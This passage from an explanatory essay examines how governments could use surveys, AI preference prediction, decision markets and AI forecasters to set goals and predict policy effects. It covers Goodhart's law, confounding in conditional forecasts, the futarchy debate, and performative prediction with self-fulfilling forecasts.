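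Their simplest method used only the points. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons connected the two. They then scored each value for each person by adding up the points that person gave to the relevant options. Suppose someone gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Self-determination was relevant to the first, second and fifth options, so it scores 30. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six, so it scores 100 however a person divides their points. This method therefore ranked cost-effectiveness first for every participant.

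The best method gave priority to the written reasons. If a person defended an option by citing self-determination and never mentioned cost, the researchers could stop counting cost as one of her reasons for it. To test the results, they asked two people who knew the survey to read participants' answers and judge which of two values mattered more to the writer. When the judges agreed, the best method matched them about 2.6 times as often as the method based on points alone.

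The two judges agreed on only 122 (45 per cent) of the 269 comparisons they both made. If informed readers disagree this often about what a person values, it isn't clear what an automated method should match. The participants could have resolved the disagreements, but nobody asked them after the survey ended. The method also produces only a ranking, so a municipality could learn that a resident puts nature above cost without learning how many euros she would spend to keep wind turbines off the horizon.

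Finding one set of values that all the residents could accept was no easier. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) used the estimated values of the same 876 people to sort them into groups whose members could accept a common set. The number of groups depended on how far each person was willing to compromise, which the researchers had to assume. Assuming the most willingness to compromise gave one group, and assuming the least gave 45, many of them containing a single person. When the researchers allowed eight groups, becoming a national energy supplier was one group's favourite option and another's least favourite.

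### Predicting what people want

Many residents never fill in a survey, but an AI system could predict their answers. In *Revealing life preferences through LLMs*, economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) investigate whether language models can reveal preferences that ordinary surveys struggle to measure.

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) defend some uses of AI predictions of people's preferences. They distinguish predictions that inform policymakers from predictions that form part of the decision procedure. A council might use predictions to find likely objections to a policy before announcing it, or to check its belief that residents would accept it. Lim and Savulescu also distinguish predicting people's preferences about a policy from inferring the values behind those preferences.

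That second distinction matters when values and forecasts are supposed to stay separate. A resident may oppose new bus routes because she expects the buses to run empty. An AI that correctly predicted her opposition would bring her private forecast into the goal, where nobody would check it. Inferring her figure for *v* would avoid this, but the Frisian survey shows how hard that is. Predicted ratings don't solve the problem either. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* points out that numbering answers from 1 for "extremely unliked" to 7 for "extremely liked" assumes equal steps between them.

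Accuracy also falls as ballots get more complicated. In *Generative AI voting*, six language models matched people's votes well when each voter picked one option, but less well in participatory budgeting, where residents choose among many projects for public money. The models predicted the winning projects more accurately than they predicted individual ballots. A conventional machine-learning model predicted better than any of the language models.

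Yan and colleagues asked language models to vote on the 27 transport policies as representatives of Chicago's 77 community areas. GPT-4o chose a policy with a 1 per cent sales tax in all ten rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same policy with half the tax in six of the ten. A council that relied on one of these models would have let its choice of supplier influence the tax rate. No Chicagoans voted, so the experiment can't show which model was closer to what the city wanted. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might agree more closely.

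Even if an AI predicted exactly what figure every resident would give for *v*, the residents would not have chosen it themselves. People who expect to vote on a weight can argue about it first and change their minds, but a prediction made in advance doesn't give them that opportunity. A resident who thinks the AI has misjudged her also has no ballot to show it. The council could check the prediction properly only by holding the vote, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

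Data about preferences are facts about people, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* warns against confusing such facts with values. Researchers who train an AI on people's preferences also have to make value choices before it can produce an answer. *Deep mechanism design* notes that they must decide which groups to sample and how to combine people's answers.

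Some citizens might still be happy to delegate. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of people would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. If residents voted for such an arrangement, they would at least have chosen who sets the weights, and could vote to take back that role.

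### How goal measures fail

Even a measure that residents chose can stop reflecting what they care about once decisions depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that people will game any measure that becomes a target. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that made a few enormous nails because its managers earned rewards for the tons of nails they produced.

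Decision markets can produce the same result without anyone cheating. Traders bet on the figure the agencies will publish, so they favour any policy that raises it, even if people's lives stay the same. If the bus city counted every free ride as a $2 saving, traders would favour policies that encouraged pointless bus journeys. The city could catch this by tracking some indicators outside the goal measure. If official savings doubled while a separate survey of household spending showed no change, something would be wrong with the official figure.

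Hanson accepts that markets would magnify errors in the measure. He replies that companies face the same difficulty when they reward chief executives and salespeople, and often seem to manage it. He adds, correctly, that any government that learns from crude statistics runs a similar risk. But a minister can ignore a statistic once it leads to absurd recommendations. Under full futarchy, those recommendations become law unless the veto market stops them or representatives redefine the measure in time.

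Hanson would guard against false reporting by having several agencies collect the same data and using the median result. Representatives could also cheat by adding a large bonus to the definition of national welfare if a certain road exists, which would force traders to approve the road. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, and says that at worst the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

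Outcomes that are hard to measure cause damage more slowly, because people who are rewarded for other results may neglect them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect everything else, so an economist might recommend a flat salary. Hanson argues that traders don't pose this problem because they only estimate results, so the welfare measure can include very rough indicators. For instance, independent commissions could rank city centres around the world for beauty and comfort, and a city's median ranking could count towards its welfare. His argument doesn't cover the officials who carry out the policies, who could still focus their effort on whatever the commissions inspect.

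If a policy destroyed the world, nobody would be left to measure the outcome or pay out bets, so traders have no reason to allow for that risk. Hanson would expand the measure to include estimates of how likely various kinds of destruction had been. Those estimates would also be forecasts, and no later result could show that they were too low.

Governments can also change the goal after seeing the results. Suppose the city in the bus example adds its routes, car trips fall by only 1 million, and the council announces that the real aim was to connect the outer suburbs. If councils could do this freely, no forecast could be shown to be wrong. But people learn what they care about partly by seeing results, so the rules have to allow some revision. Under Hanson's rules, representatives can change the definition of welfare for future decisions, while the agencies keep publishing the figure for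 every old definition that still has open bets. A city without betting markets could get much of the benefit by publishing the old score next to the new one.

A goal is easier to revise if forecasters report each outcome separately. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) recommends applying preferences after the prediction when objectives may change. If the bus city's forecasters had supplied only the totals at $3 a trip, a council that lowered its figure to $1 would have to ask them for new ones. If they had listed savings and trips separately, a clerk could calculate the new totals. Gans makes an exception when the people deciding are bad at applying the weights themselves, because building preferences into the prediction may then work better.

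Hanson's extra market on the following year's definition of welfare can let an expected revision block a bad policy. This market would give more power to representatives who knew privately which changes were coming, which he considers an acceptable drawback. It can block the policy only if somebody notices the mistake in the current definition before the policy passes, and if traders believe that the legislature will correct it within the year.

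## Asking what a policy would cause

Once a government has a goal measure, it should usually ask forecasters what effect the policy would have on that measure. A conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen to the measure if the policy goes ahead, can be perfectly accurate without showing that effect.

### An election in a bad economy

Alexander gives the example of somebody asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A bad economy in 2026 would make the Republican president unpopular and help the Democrats win, and it might last into 2027. A good forecaster should therefore say yes, even if she thinks a Democratic victory would not harm the economy.

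Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. They assume that the winner has no effect on the economy at all.

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a slump afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downturn | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| No downturn | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Four-fifths of Democratic wins follow a downturn, so the chance of a slump after a Democratic win is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 per cent. After a Republican win it is 20 per cent. If an outside force picked the winner and left everything else alone, the chance would be 35 per cent under either party. Anyone who compared only the first two figures would wrongly conclude that electing Democrats raises the risk of a slump.

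Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the conditional probability of an outcome Y given that A happens. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(A)) for the probability of Y if someone makes A happen without changing its usual causes. If Y is a slump and A is a Democratic win, P(Y | A) is 50 per cent and P(Y | do(A)) is 35 per cent. The causal effect of electing Democrats is P(Y | do(A)) minus P(Y | do(not A)), which here is zero. The downturn is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

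*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains that the two probabilities are equal when the forecaster knows the full situation and nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome. A forecaster who already knew that a downturn had begun would give a 60 per cent chance of a slump whoever won, and that answer would be right on both readings of the question.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 post on Alexander's blog, gives an example in which Democratic policies always add 3 percentage points more to GDP than Republican ones. There is also a 25 per cent chance that somebody strikes oil before the election, which would boost the economy and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. The conditional forecasts are then 5.3 per cent growth under the Democrats and 3.9 per cent under the Republicans, a gap of 1.4 points, which is less than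 half the real effect.

### Why letting the market decide may not help

A decision market produces conditional forecasts, so it has the same problem. Hanson raised it in a 1999 talk and again in his slides for *Conditional Markets* (2002). *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by the blogger Anders_H, makes the general case with an imagined election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, in which traders bet on a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios. Clinton wins in three and Bush in four, and each group includes one scenario with an attack, which would happen whoever won. Traders would therefore put the risk at a third under Clinton and a quarter under Bush, although they all know that the election doesn't affect it.

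Caspar Oesterheld restated the point in terms of decision theory in 2017. He argued that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which favours the action whose adoption would be the best news, whereas most people would want a government to choose the action with the best effects.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the anonymous blogger Dynomight, made the argument widely known. Suppose traders hear a rumour that the chair of Tesla's board hates Elon Musk and wants to ruin him. Firing him would suggest that the rumour was true and that she might wreck the company next. The share price conditional on his dismissal would therefore be low, even if traders thought a new chief executive would do a better job.

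Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the board promises to follow the market, which would keep the chair's motives from influencing the decision. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, so you would pay up to 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin first and refund you unless its true chance of heads is above half. If you think the coin is equally likely to be a 20 per cent coin or a 60 per cent coin, the bet only goes ahead with the 60 per cent coin, so the contract is worth up to 60 cents to you. A good market works like a less reliable scanner. If other traders may learn more about the coin before the market closes, a bet that is not refunded at the close is probably better than it first looked.

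This would matter less if the best option still had the highest price, but Dynomight's next example shows that it may not. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. At the end of the week, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice given what people know now. But a trader should pay more for B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

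Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets below some price. Two traders could agree about everything that would happen if the bet went ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases. They would expect the same return under any payout formula, so they would pay the same price despite holding different beliefs about the policy. The proof does not cover schemes in which some bets go ahead regardless of the price.

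### What traders did with the two coins

Bolton Bailey ran the example as a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. He arranged for traders to learn the true nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Traders knew coin B was the slightly worse coin, yet they quickly bid it up to 90 per cent, as the site's newsletter recounts in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. One user set up extra markets on both coins to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

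A price of 90 cents makes sense for a contract that will probably count only if coin B always lands heads. If traders were certain to choose the right coin after the reveal, a B contract would be worth almost $1. If they had a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one, it would be worth 0.59 × 0.95 ÷ (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05), or about 96 cents. At 90 cents, traders were allowing for a roughly 14 per cent chance of choosing the wrong coin.

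The rule for choosing a coin nevertheless worked well. Prices reflected the true odds by the time the market closed, so the chance of heads was 59 per cent plus 60 per cent of the remaining 41, or about 84 per cent, much better than always flipping coin A. But the earlier prices could mislead anyone who took them as advice. With the same 5 per cent error rate, a coin with only a 10 per cent chance of always landing heads would trade at 68 cents, above coin A.

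Dynomight then described a version in which the bias could last until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so either event is equally likely to come first. Coin B should trade at about 74 cents while traders wait, and if the close comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be much larger. If coin B had a 45 per cent chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at 62 cents, and if the close came first, the organiser would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

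### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody decides only afterwards. He advises avoiding that sequence. A government that isn't sure when it will want to decide can hold a separate market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Bets on flipping coin B now would count only if the organiser flipped it before learning anything more, so they would trade at 59 cents, just below bets on coin A. If waiting were free and the truth was sure to come out, "wait" would trade at about 84 cents and win.

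A commenter on Dynomight's post reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Traders can pay extra for coin B only because they expect somebody better informed to make the final choice. If a trader's own bid would push B into first place, she can't treat B's lead as evidence that somebody else knows something. If nobody will learn anything new, no trader should want to push a 59 per cent coin above a 60 per cent one.

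The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market artificial because traders know the exact odds, the reveal is scheduled, and the market settles itself. This is a weak defence of decision markets. The coin argument only requires traders to be uncertain about a policy, and governments regularly receive inflation figures and inquiry reports on dates announced in advance.

Hanson is right that timing matters, and Dynomight is right that a conditional price is not a causal estimate unless somebody arranges the timing carefully. How often a government could do this remains in dispute. Hanson's illustrative rule for futarchy compares prices over two weeks, so news can arrive between the earliest prices and the decision. He has since recommended measuring prices over a short, announced period, which is safer but means a manipulator would have to distort prices for less time.

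### How the market's own rule can create the bias

Critics have since argued that a market can produce the bias without any outside news, because traders hold scattered information about the state of the country and the market's verdict reveals some of it. Suppose national welfare will be 0.70 in good times and 0.40 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that a grand new palace for parliament would lower it by 0.01 in either case. If traders come to believe that markets approve palaces 70 per cent of the time in good times and 30 per cent in bad, approval becomes a sign of good times:

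| | Welfare if the palace goes ahead | Welfare if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Effect of the choice alone | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The palace passes, even though every trader knows it is a waste of money. An economic rescue plan could fail for the opposite reason. If traders see approval as a sign of a crisis, they will set a low price on welfare with the plan, even if the plan would help.

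This argument is weaker if traders can watch both prices right up to a fixed deadline. They can then see which way the decision is going, so they learn little from the approval itself, and the price with the palace should fall towards 0.54. But the price without it could stay too low. The exchange will refund bets on the rejected option, so nobody profits from correcting that price unless she can buy enough to reverse the decision. The argument is only theoretical so far. Hanson also thinks theory has limits here, and wrote in *Decision Selection Bias* that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

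### Remedies and their costs

Hanson's oldest remedy is for the people who will decide to share what they know, either by publishing it or by trading. Suppose a board knows which of two equally likely situations its company is in:

| Situation | Share price if the chief executive goes | Share price if she stays | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak company | $60 | $40 | Removes her |
| Strong company | $95 | $100 | Keeps her |

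Outsiders, who don't know which situation is real, should prefer to remove her, because the average is $77.50 if she goes and $70 if she stays. But the conditional prices would be $60 if she goes and $100 if she stays, because outsiders know the board will keep her only if the company is strong. If the directors traded, prices would move towards the figures for the real situation. Hanson calls such examples a worst case and thinks these reversals are rare. A board this well informed would also not need a market. Letting directors trade has a drawback, since they could bet heavily on one option and then vote for whichever choice made them money. Governments also have secrets that they cannot publish.

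Fixing the moment of decision keeps information that nobody has yet from affecting the choice. Hanson would also pay more for information just before the prices are used to decide, so that traders reveal anything they are holding back. With a fixed deadline, the government has to either ignore whatever it learns afterward or choose "wait" and accept the delay.

Choosing at random removes the bias most reliably, because a coin toss shares no causes with the economy. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a decision-maker who rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and she decides however she likes, including by following the market prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and she decides by coin toss. Traders are therefore betting on the result of a randomised trial, even though it takes place only one time in twenty.

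Bets must count only in the random cases. If a coin toss decided 5 per cent of the elections in the earlier example and bets counted in all of them, the apparent difference between the parties would shrink only from 30 percentage points to 28.5. If bets counted only in the elections decided by coin toss, both prices would correctly be 35 per cent.

The obvious drawback, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, is that a government must occasionally adopt a policy it expects to be worse. Dynomight hopes that NATO would not decide on a no-fly zone this way. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes a futarchy would otherwise accept, because dropping a planned change is usually cheaper than making an unplanned one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens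 with it could still be biased. One reader asked whether the bets would need to count only in the random rejections, and the election arithmetic suggests they would.

Another way to limit the downside of randomising is to do it less often. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes randomising 0.1 per cent of decisions. Traders would then earn money only one time in a thousand, so an organiser who would normally spend $10,000 to attract them would have to offer $10 million. The post argues that an insurer could cover this for about $10,010, since it would pay out so rarely, and a commenter suggests letting traders use the same money in a thousand markets at once. Other commenters doubt that anyone would tie up large sums for so little. They also worry that somebody could spend $1 million distorting a price and usually get it all back. The post's defenders expect other traders to bet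 equally large sums against the manipulator, but those traders would usually just get their money back too, without a profit. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes payment rules that reward honest forecasts when decisions are partly random, but these still require some choices to be made by lot.

Nobody can choose a president by lottery, so Hanson has suggested election markets whose bets count only if the vote is almost tied, when chance more or less picks the winner. However, a narrow result may have effects, such as riots, that a clear victory would not have.

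*Mantic Monday* proposes instead that traders bet today on where the two conditional prices will stand on the day before the election. By then everybody will know about the oil, and both markets will still have a price, whoever goes on to win. The expected prices are 6.25 per cent growth under the Democrats and 3.25 per cent under the Republicans, which gives the correct difference of 3 percentage points. The method fails if voters respond to something that traders haven't noticed by election eve, for example if many people privately feel better off before the statistics show it.

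### Asking an AI forecaster

A prediction market can only pay out on observable events, and nobody can observe how the economy would have done if the other candidate had won. An AI forecast doesn't depend on a payout, so a government can ask a model about a policy's causal effect directly. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models by asking what would have happened to an outcome if the government had never introduced a particular policy. In some prompts, the model had to list the main ways the policy could affect the outcome, then the confounders, before answering.

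The experts Alexander consulted weren't enthusiastic about simply telling an AI to answer the causal question. The model may still answer the conditional question instead. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a language model has to recognise that a question changes the facts and then reason consistently from the changed facts, and it can fail at either step.

The experts preferred to build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. In the election example, a user would ask for the chance of a slump under each winner, with and without a downturn. The answers would be 60 per cent after a downturn and 10 per cent without one, whichever party won. She would then average each party's two figures using the overall chance of a downturn, 50 per cent, and get 35 per cent for both parties.

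Anders_H considered the same method for markets in 2015 and thought it impractical, because each extra confounder multiplies the number of markets and the exchange would have to cancel nearly all of them. Ten yes-or-no confounders produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander paid $8 for one AI forecast. At that price, forecasting all 1,024 would cost about $8,200, which a government could easily afford.

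The AI still needs to hold the right things fixed. Dynomight, who dislikes the method, warns that the list of fixed factors must include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision changes. For a cut in police funding, the forecast should hold the existing crime rate fixed, since rising crime affects both police budgets and later crime. It should not hold the number of patrols fixed, because fewer patrols are one of the ways the cut would affect crime. Experts may disagree about which factors belong on the list, and making forecasts easier to produce does not resolve that disagreement.

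At least one forecasting company already combines conditional forecasts in this way, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works. Testing the method is hard because history can't be rerun, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are turning to a strategy game that they can replay with one thing changed. The conditional forecasts being combined may also be unreliable, because AI has had trouble with such questions.

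### A template for a policy question

A question about a policy's effects should separate the policy from the reasons for adopting it. One way to do this is to ask the forecaster to imagine that a lottery decided whether to adopt the policy.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The policy, who adopts it and when | The council cuts the police budget by 10 per cent on 1 April 2027 |
| The alternative | The budget rises with inflation |
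| How the choice comes about | A lottery on 31 March picks one of the two |
| What stays the same | Everything before the lottery, including crime rates and unemployment |
| What may change | Anything that follows from the choice, including the number of patrols |
| The outcome and its source | Burglaries in 2029, according to the national crime survey |
| The form of the answer | A range for each option, and a range for the difference |

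In full, the council's question might read: "Suppose a lottery on 31 March 2027 decides whether the council cuts the police budget by 10 per cent or raises it with inflation. How many burglaries will the national crime survey record for 2029 in each case, and how large is the difference?" The council should also ask which confounders the forecaster considered and how the answer would change under different assumptions about each. It should request an ordinary conditional forecast of burglaries under the policy it actually expects to adopt, because that is the only one of these answers it can later check against what happened. And it should tell the forecaster whether it plans to publish the forecasts, since residents and burglars may react to them.

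## Dealing with forecasts that change the outcome

If a council publishes a forecast of rising burglaries, some residents will buy better locks, and the forecast may turn out too high. The forecaster could allow for this by predicting a smaller rise. But fewer residents would then buy locks, so she would have to adjust the forecast again. Whether she can find a forecast that stays correct once published depends on how residents react to it.

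### Forecasts that stay correct

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a petrol shortage next week. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, which makes one more likely. Write *p* for the published probability and *f*(*p*) for the true probability once drivers have read it. This *reaction function* might be *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which gives the following results:

| Published chance | True chance after people read it |
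|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A published forecast *p* is correct only if it equals *f*(*p*), the actual value after people have reacted to the forecast. Solving *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* gives 0.2*p* = 0.1, so *p* is 0.5. This value is called the *fixed point*.

If the same situation came up every week, the newspaper could find the fixed point by trial and error. After publishing 90 per cent for a while, it would see shortages in 82 per cent of weeks. It would then publish 82 and see shortages in 75.6 per cent. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 50.

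Suppose the chance of a shortage is 10 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing, and 50 per cent if it prints a forecast of 50 per cent. Both a private forecast of 10 per cent and a public forecast of 50 per cent would be correct, but publishing makes a shortage five times as likely.

### When no forecast is correct

Suppose officials close a flood barrier only if the forecast chance of a flood is above 50 per cent. A flood is certain if the barrier is open and impossible if it is closed. Any probability the forecaster publishes will then be wrong. If she publishes 50 per cent or less, the officials leave the barrier open and the town floods. If she publishes anything higher, they close it and the town stays dry.

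In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this kind of feedback that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), three economists answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. All three showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's reactions to it are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

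The proof for a single probability can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the true probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction curve runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point. The proof doesn't apply to the flood barrier because its curve runs along the top of the square as far as one half and then jumps to the bottom.

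It is less clear how often real reactions meet the condition. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Governments also like fixed thresholds, such as alert levels, which produce the jumps that the proof rules out. Officials who use some discretion can restore the fixed point. For example, if the chance that they close the barrier equals the forecast, *p*, the chance of a flood is 1 − *p*, and a forecast of 50 per cent is correct.

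The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that works even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react, as long as the forecaster can choose between forecasts at random. An algorithm makes a long series of forecasts, choosing each one so that the errors across the series roughly cancel out, whatever happens. For each new case, the forecaster then picks one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules at random.

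His simplest example shows why randomness helps. Suppose the true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster can still toss a coin to decide between publishing 50 per cent and 50.1 per cent. The true chances are then 51 and 49.1 per cent, which average 50.05 per cent, the same as the average of her two forecasts.

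Perdomo himself doubts that such forecasts are worth having. This forecaster always says about 50 per cent, so her forecasts don't help anyone tell when the event will happen. If she had announced 0 instead, the event would have happened only 1 per cent of the time, and her forecasts would have been far closer to the outcomes. Using the method also requires observing many outcomes under the same pattern of reactions, and halving its error takes about four times as many outcomes, so a bank with thousands of loan applicants could use it but a government preparing for one referendum could not.

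### Models that change their own data

Loan models raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Next year the bank retrains the model on data that include her default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the subject to machine learning, measure a model's error in a way that takes this feedback into account. They call the measure *performative risk*:

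PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's adjustable settings. *Z* is a single case, such as an applicant's details and whether she defaulted. *D*(θ) is the population of cases that results when the bank uses the model with those settings. The loss, ℓ, is the penalty for the model's error on one case, such as the squared error, and E means the average. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the outcomes that its use produces.

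The settings appear twice in the formula because they affect both what the model predicts and what happens to the applicants. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that there are two ways to reduce the error. The bank can fit the model better to the world as it is, which they call learning, or it can push people into behaving more predictably, which they call steering.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would have had a smaller average error on the data that this model produced, so retraining on that data would give the bank the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is the average error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast with a bank and invented numbers, shows that these can be different models.

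Half the applicants look risky and half look safe. The bank forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky ones and 0.5 − θ for the safe ones. It sets interest rates according to this forecast, so the forecast affects the true default rates, which are 0.7 + 0.25θ for the risky applicants and 0.3 − 0.25θ for the safe ones.

| Setting θ | Forecast for risky applicants | Their true default rate | Average squared error, all applicants |
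|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is the only one in the table whose forecasts are true. The optimal model overstates the risk, forecasting 90 per cent when the true figure is 80, but has the smallest average error. Its exaggerated forecasts cause more high-risk applicants and fewer low-risk applicants to default, which makes both groups easier to predict. A forecaster paid according to a Brier score can have the same incentive to exaggerate.

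Banks usually deal with changing data by retraining, and here that leads to the stable model. Starting from θ = 0.2, the bank sees 75 per cent of risky applicants default and moves θ to 0.25. It then sees 76.25 per cent default and moves θ to 0.2625, and so on towards 0.267. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The size of the shift is the least total movement needed to turn one population of cases into the other. The curvature, γ (gamma), describes how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. The smoothness constant, β (beta), limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. If εβ is small compared with γ, new data can move the best settings only slightly. Each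 round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

For a single published probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the petrol example ε is 0.8, which is why each correction left four-fifths of the distance. In the flood example where officials use discretion, ε is 1 and retraining never settles. A forecast of 90 per cent leads to floods 10 per cent of the time, so the forecaster changes it to 10 per cent, which leads to floods 90 per cent of the time. She alternates between the two for ever, although a forecast of 50 per cent would have been correct. With the strict threshold, she alternates between 0 and 100 per cent.

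Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model, but can be far apart when the data react more strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all the models available. The bank would not see this in its own records, because at a stable point the data always seem to confirm the model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber.

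### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which depositors read before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their example the reaction function is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

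The part after the first *p* is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. The chance of a run is 10 per cent if the AI publishes 10 per cent, and 90 per cent if it publishes 90. Both forecasts are correct and have the same expected Brier score (0.09), but the second makes a run nine times as likely. Studying the bank's accounts further can't show which to publish, because the accounts are the same in both cases. Choosing a forecast means choosing how likely a run is, which is a value choice. In this example, the newspaper or the AI's developer makes that choice without asking anyone.

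Luck could also determine which forecast the AI settles on. If it first publishes 65 per cent, the true probability becomes about 66, and repeated corrections raise the forecast to 90. If it starts at 55, the true probability becomes about 54, and corrections lower the forecast to 10.

Multiple fixed points can arise only if people react strongly to the forecast. If a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than one point, there is just one fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. They suggest that people could try to use such a forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. Alternatively, a regulator could see all three forecasts and choose one, which would at least give the decision to somebody accountable. But depositors who learned that the regulator had picked the most reassuring number might stop believing it, and that would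 change the reaction function.

An accurate forecast can do harm even without several fixed points. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond best to radiotherapy. With some invented survival rates, the result might look like this:

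| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Six-month survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

Medical researchers often score a model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are the same size, the model's score improves from 0.60 to 0.70 after the hospital adopts the rule, because patients whom radiotherapy would have saved are now dying.

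A calibration check would show that something had changed, because patients given a 50 per cent chance of survival now survive only 30 per cent of the time. But a useful model would also fail this check. If doctors give extra treatment to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the treatment works, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not helped them. Either the doctors did not change treatment, or they changed it only for patients on whom it had no effect.

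They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' health with that of other doctors' patients. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulated patients, and the proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They do not measure how many real patients such models have harmed. But doctors do use prognostic scores in the way they worry about, to avoid aggressive treatment for small cell lung cancer when the outlook is poor.

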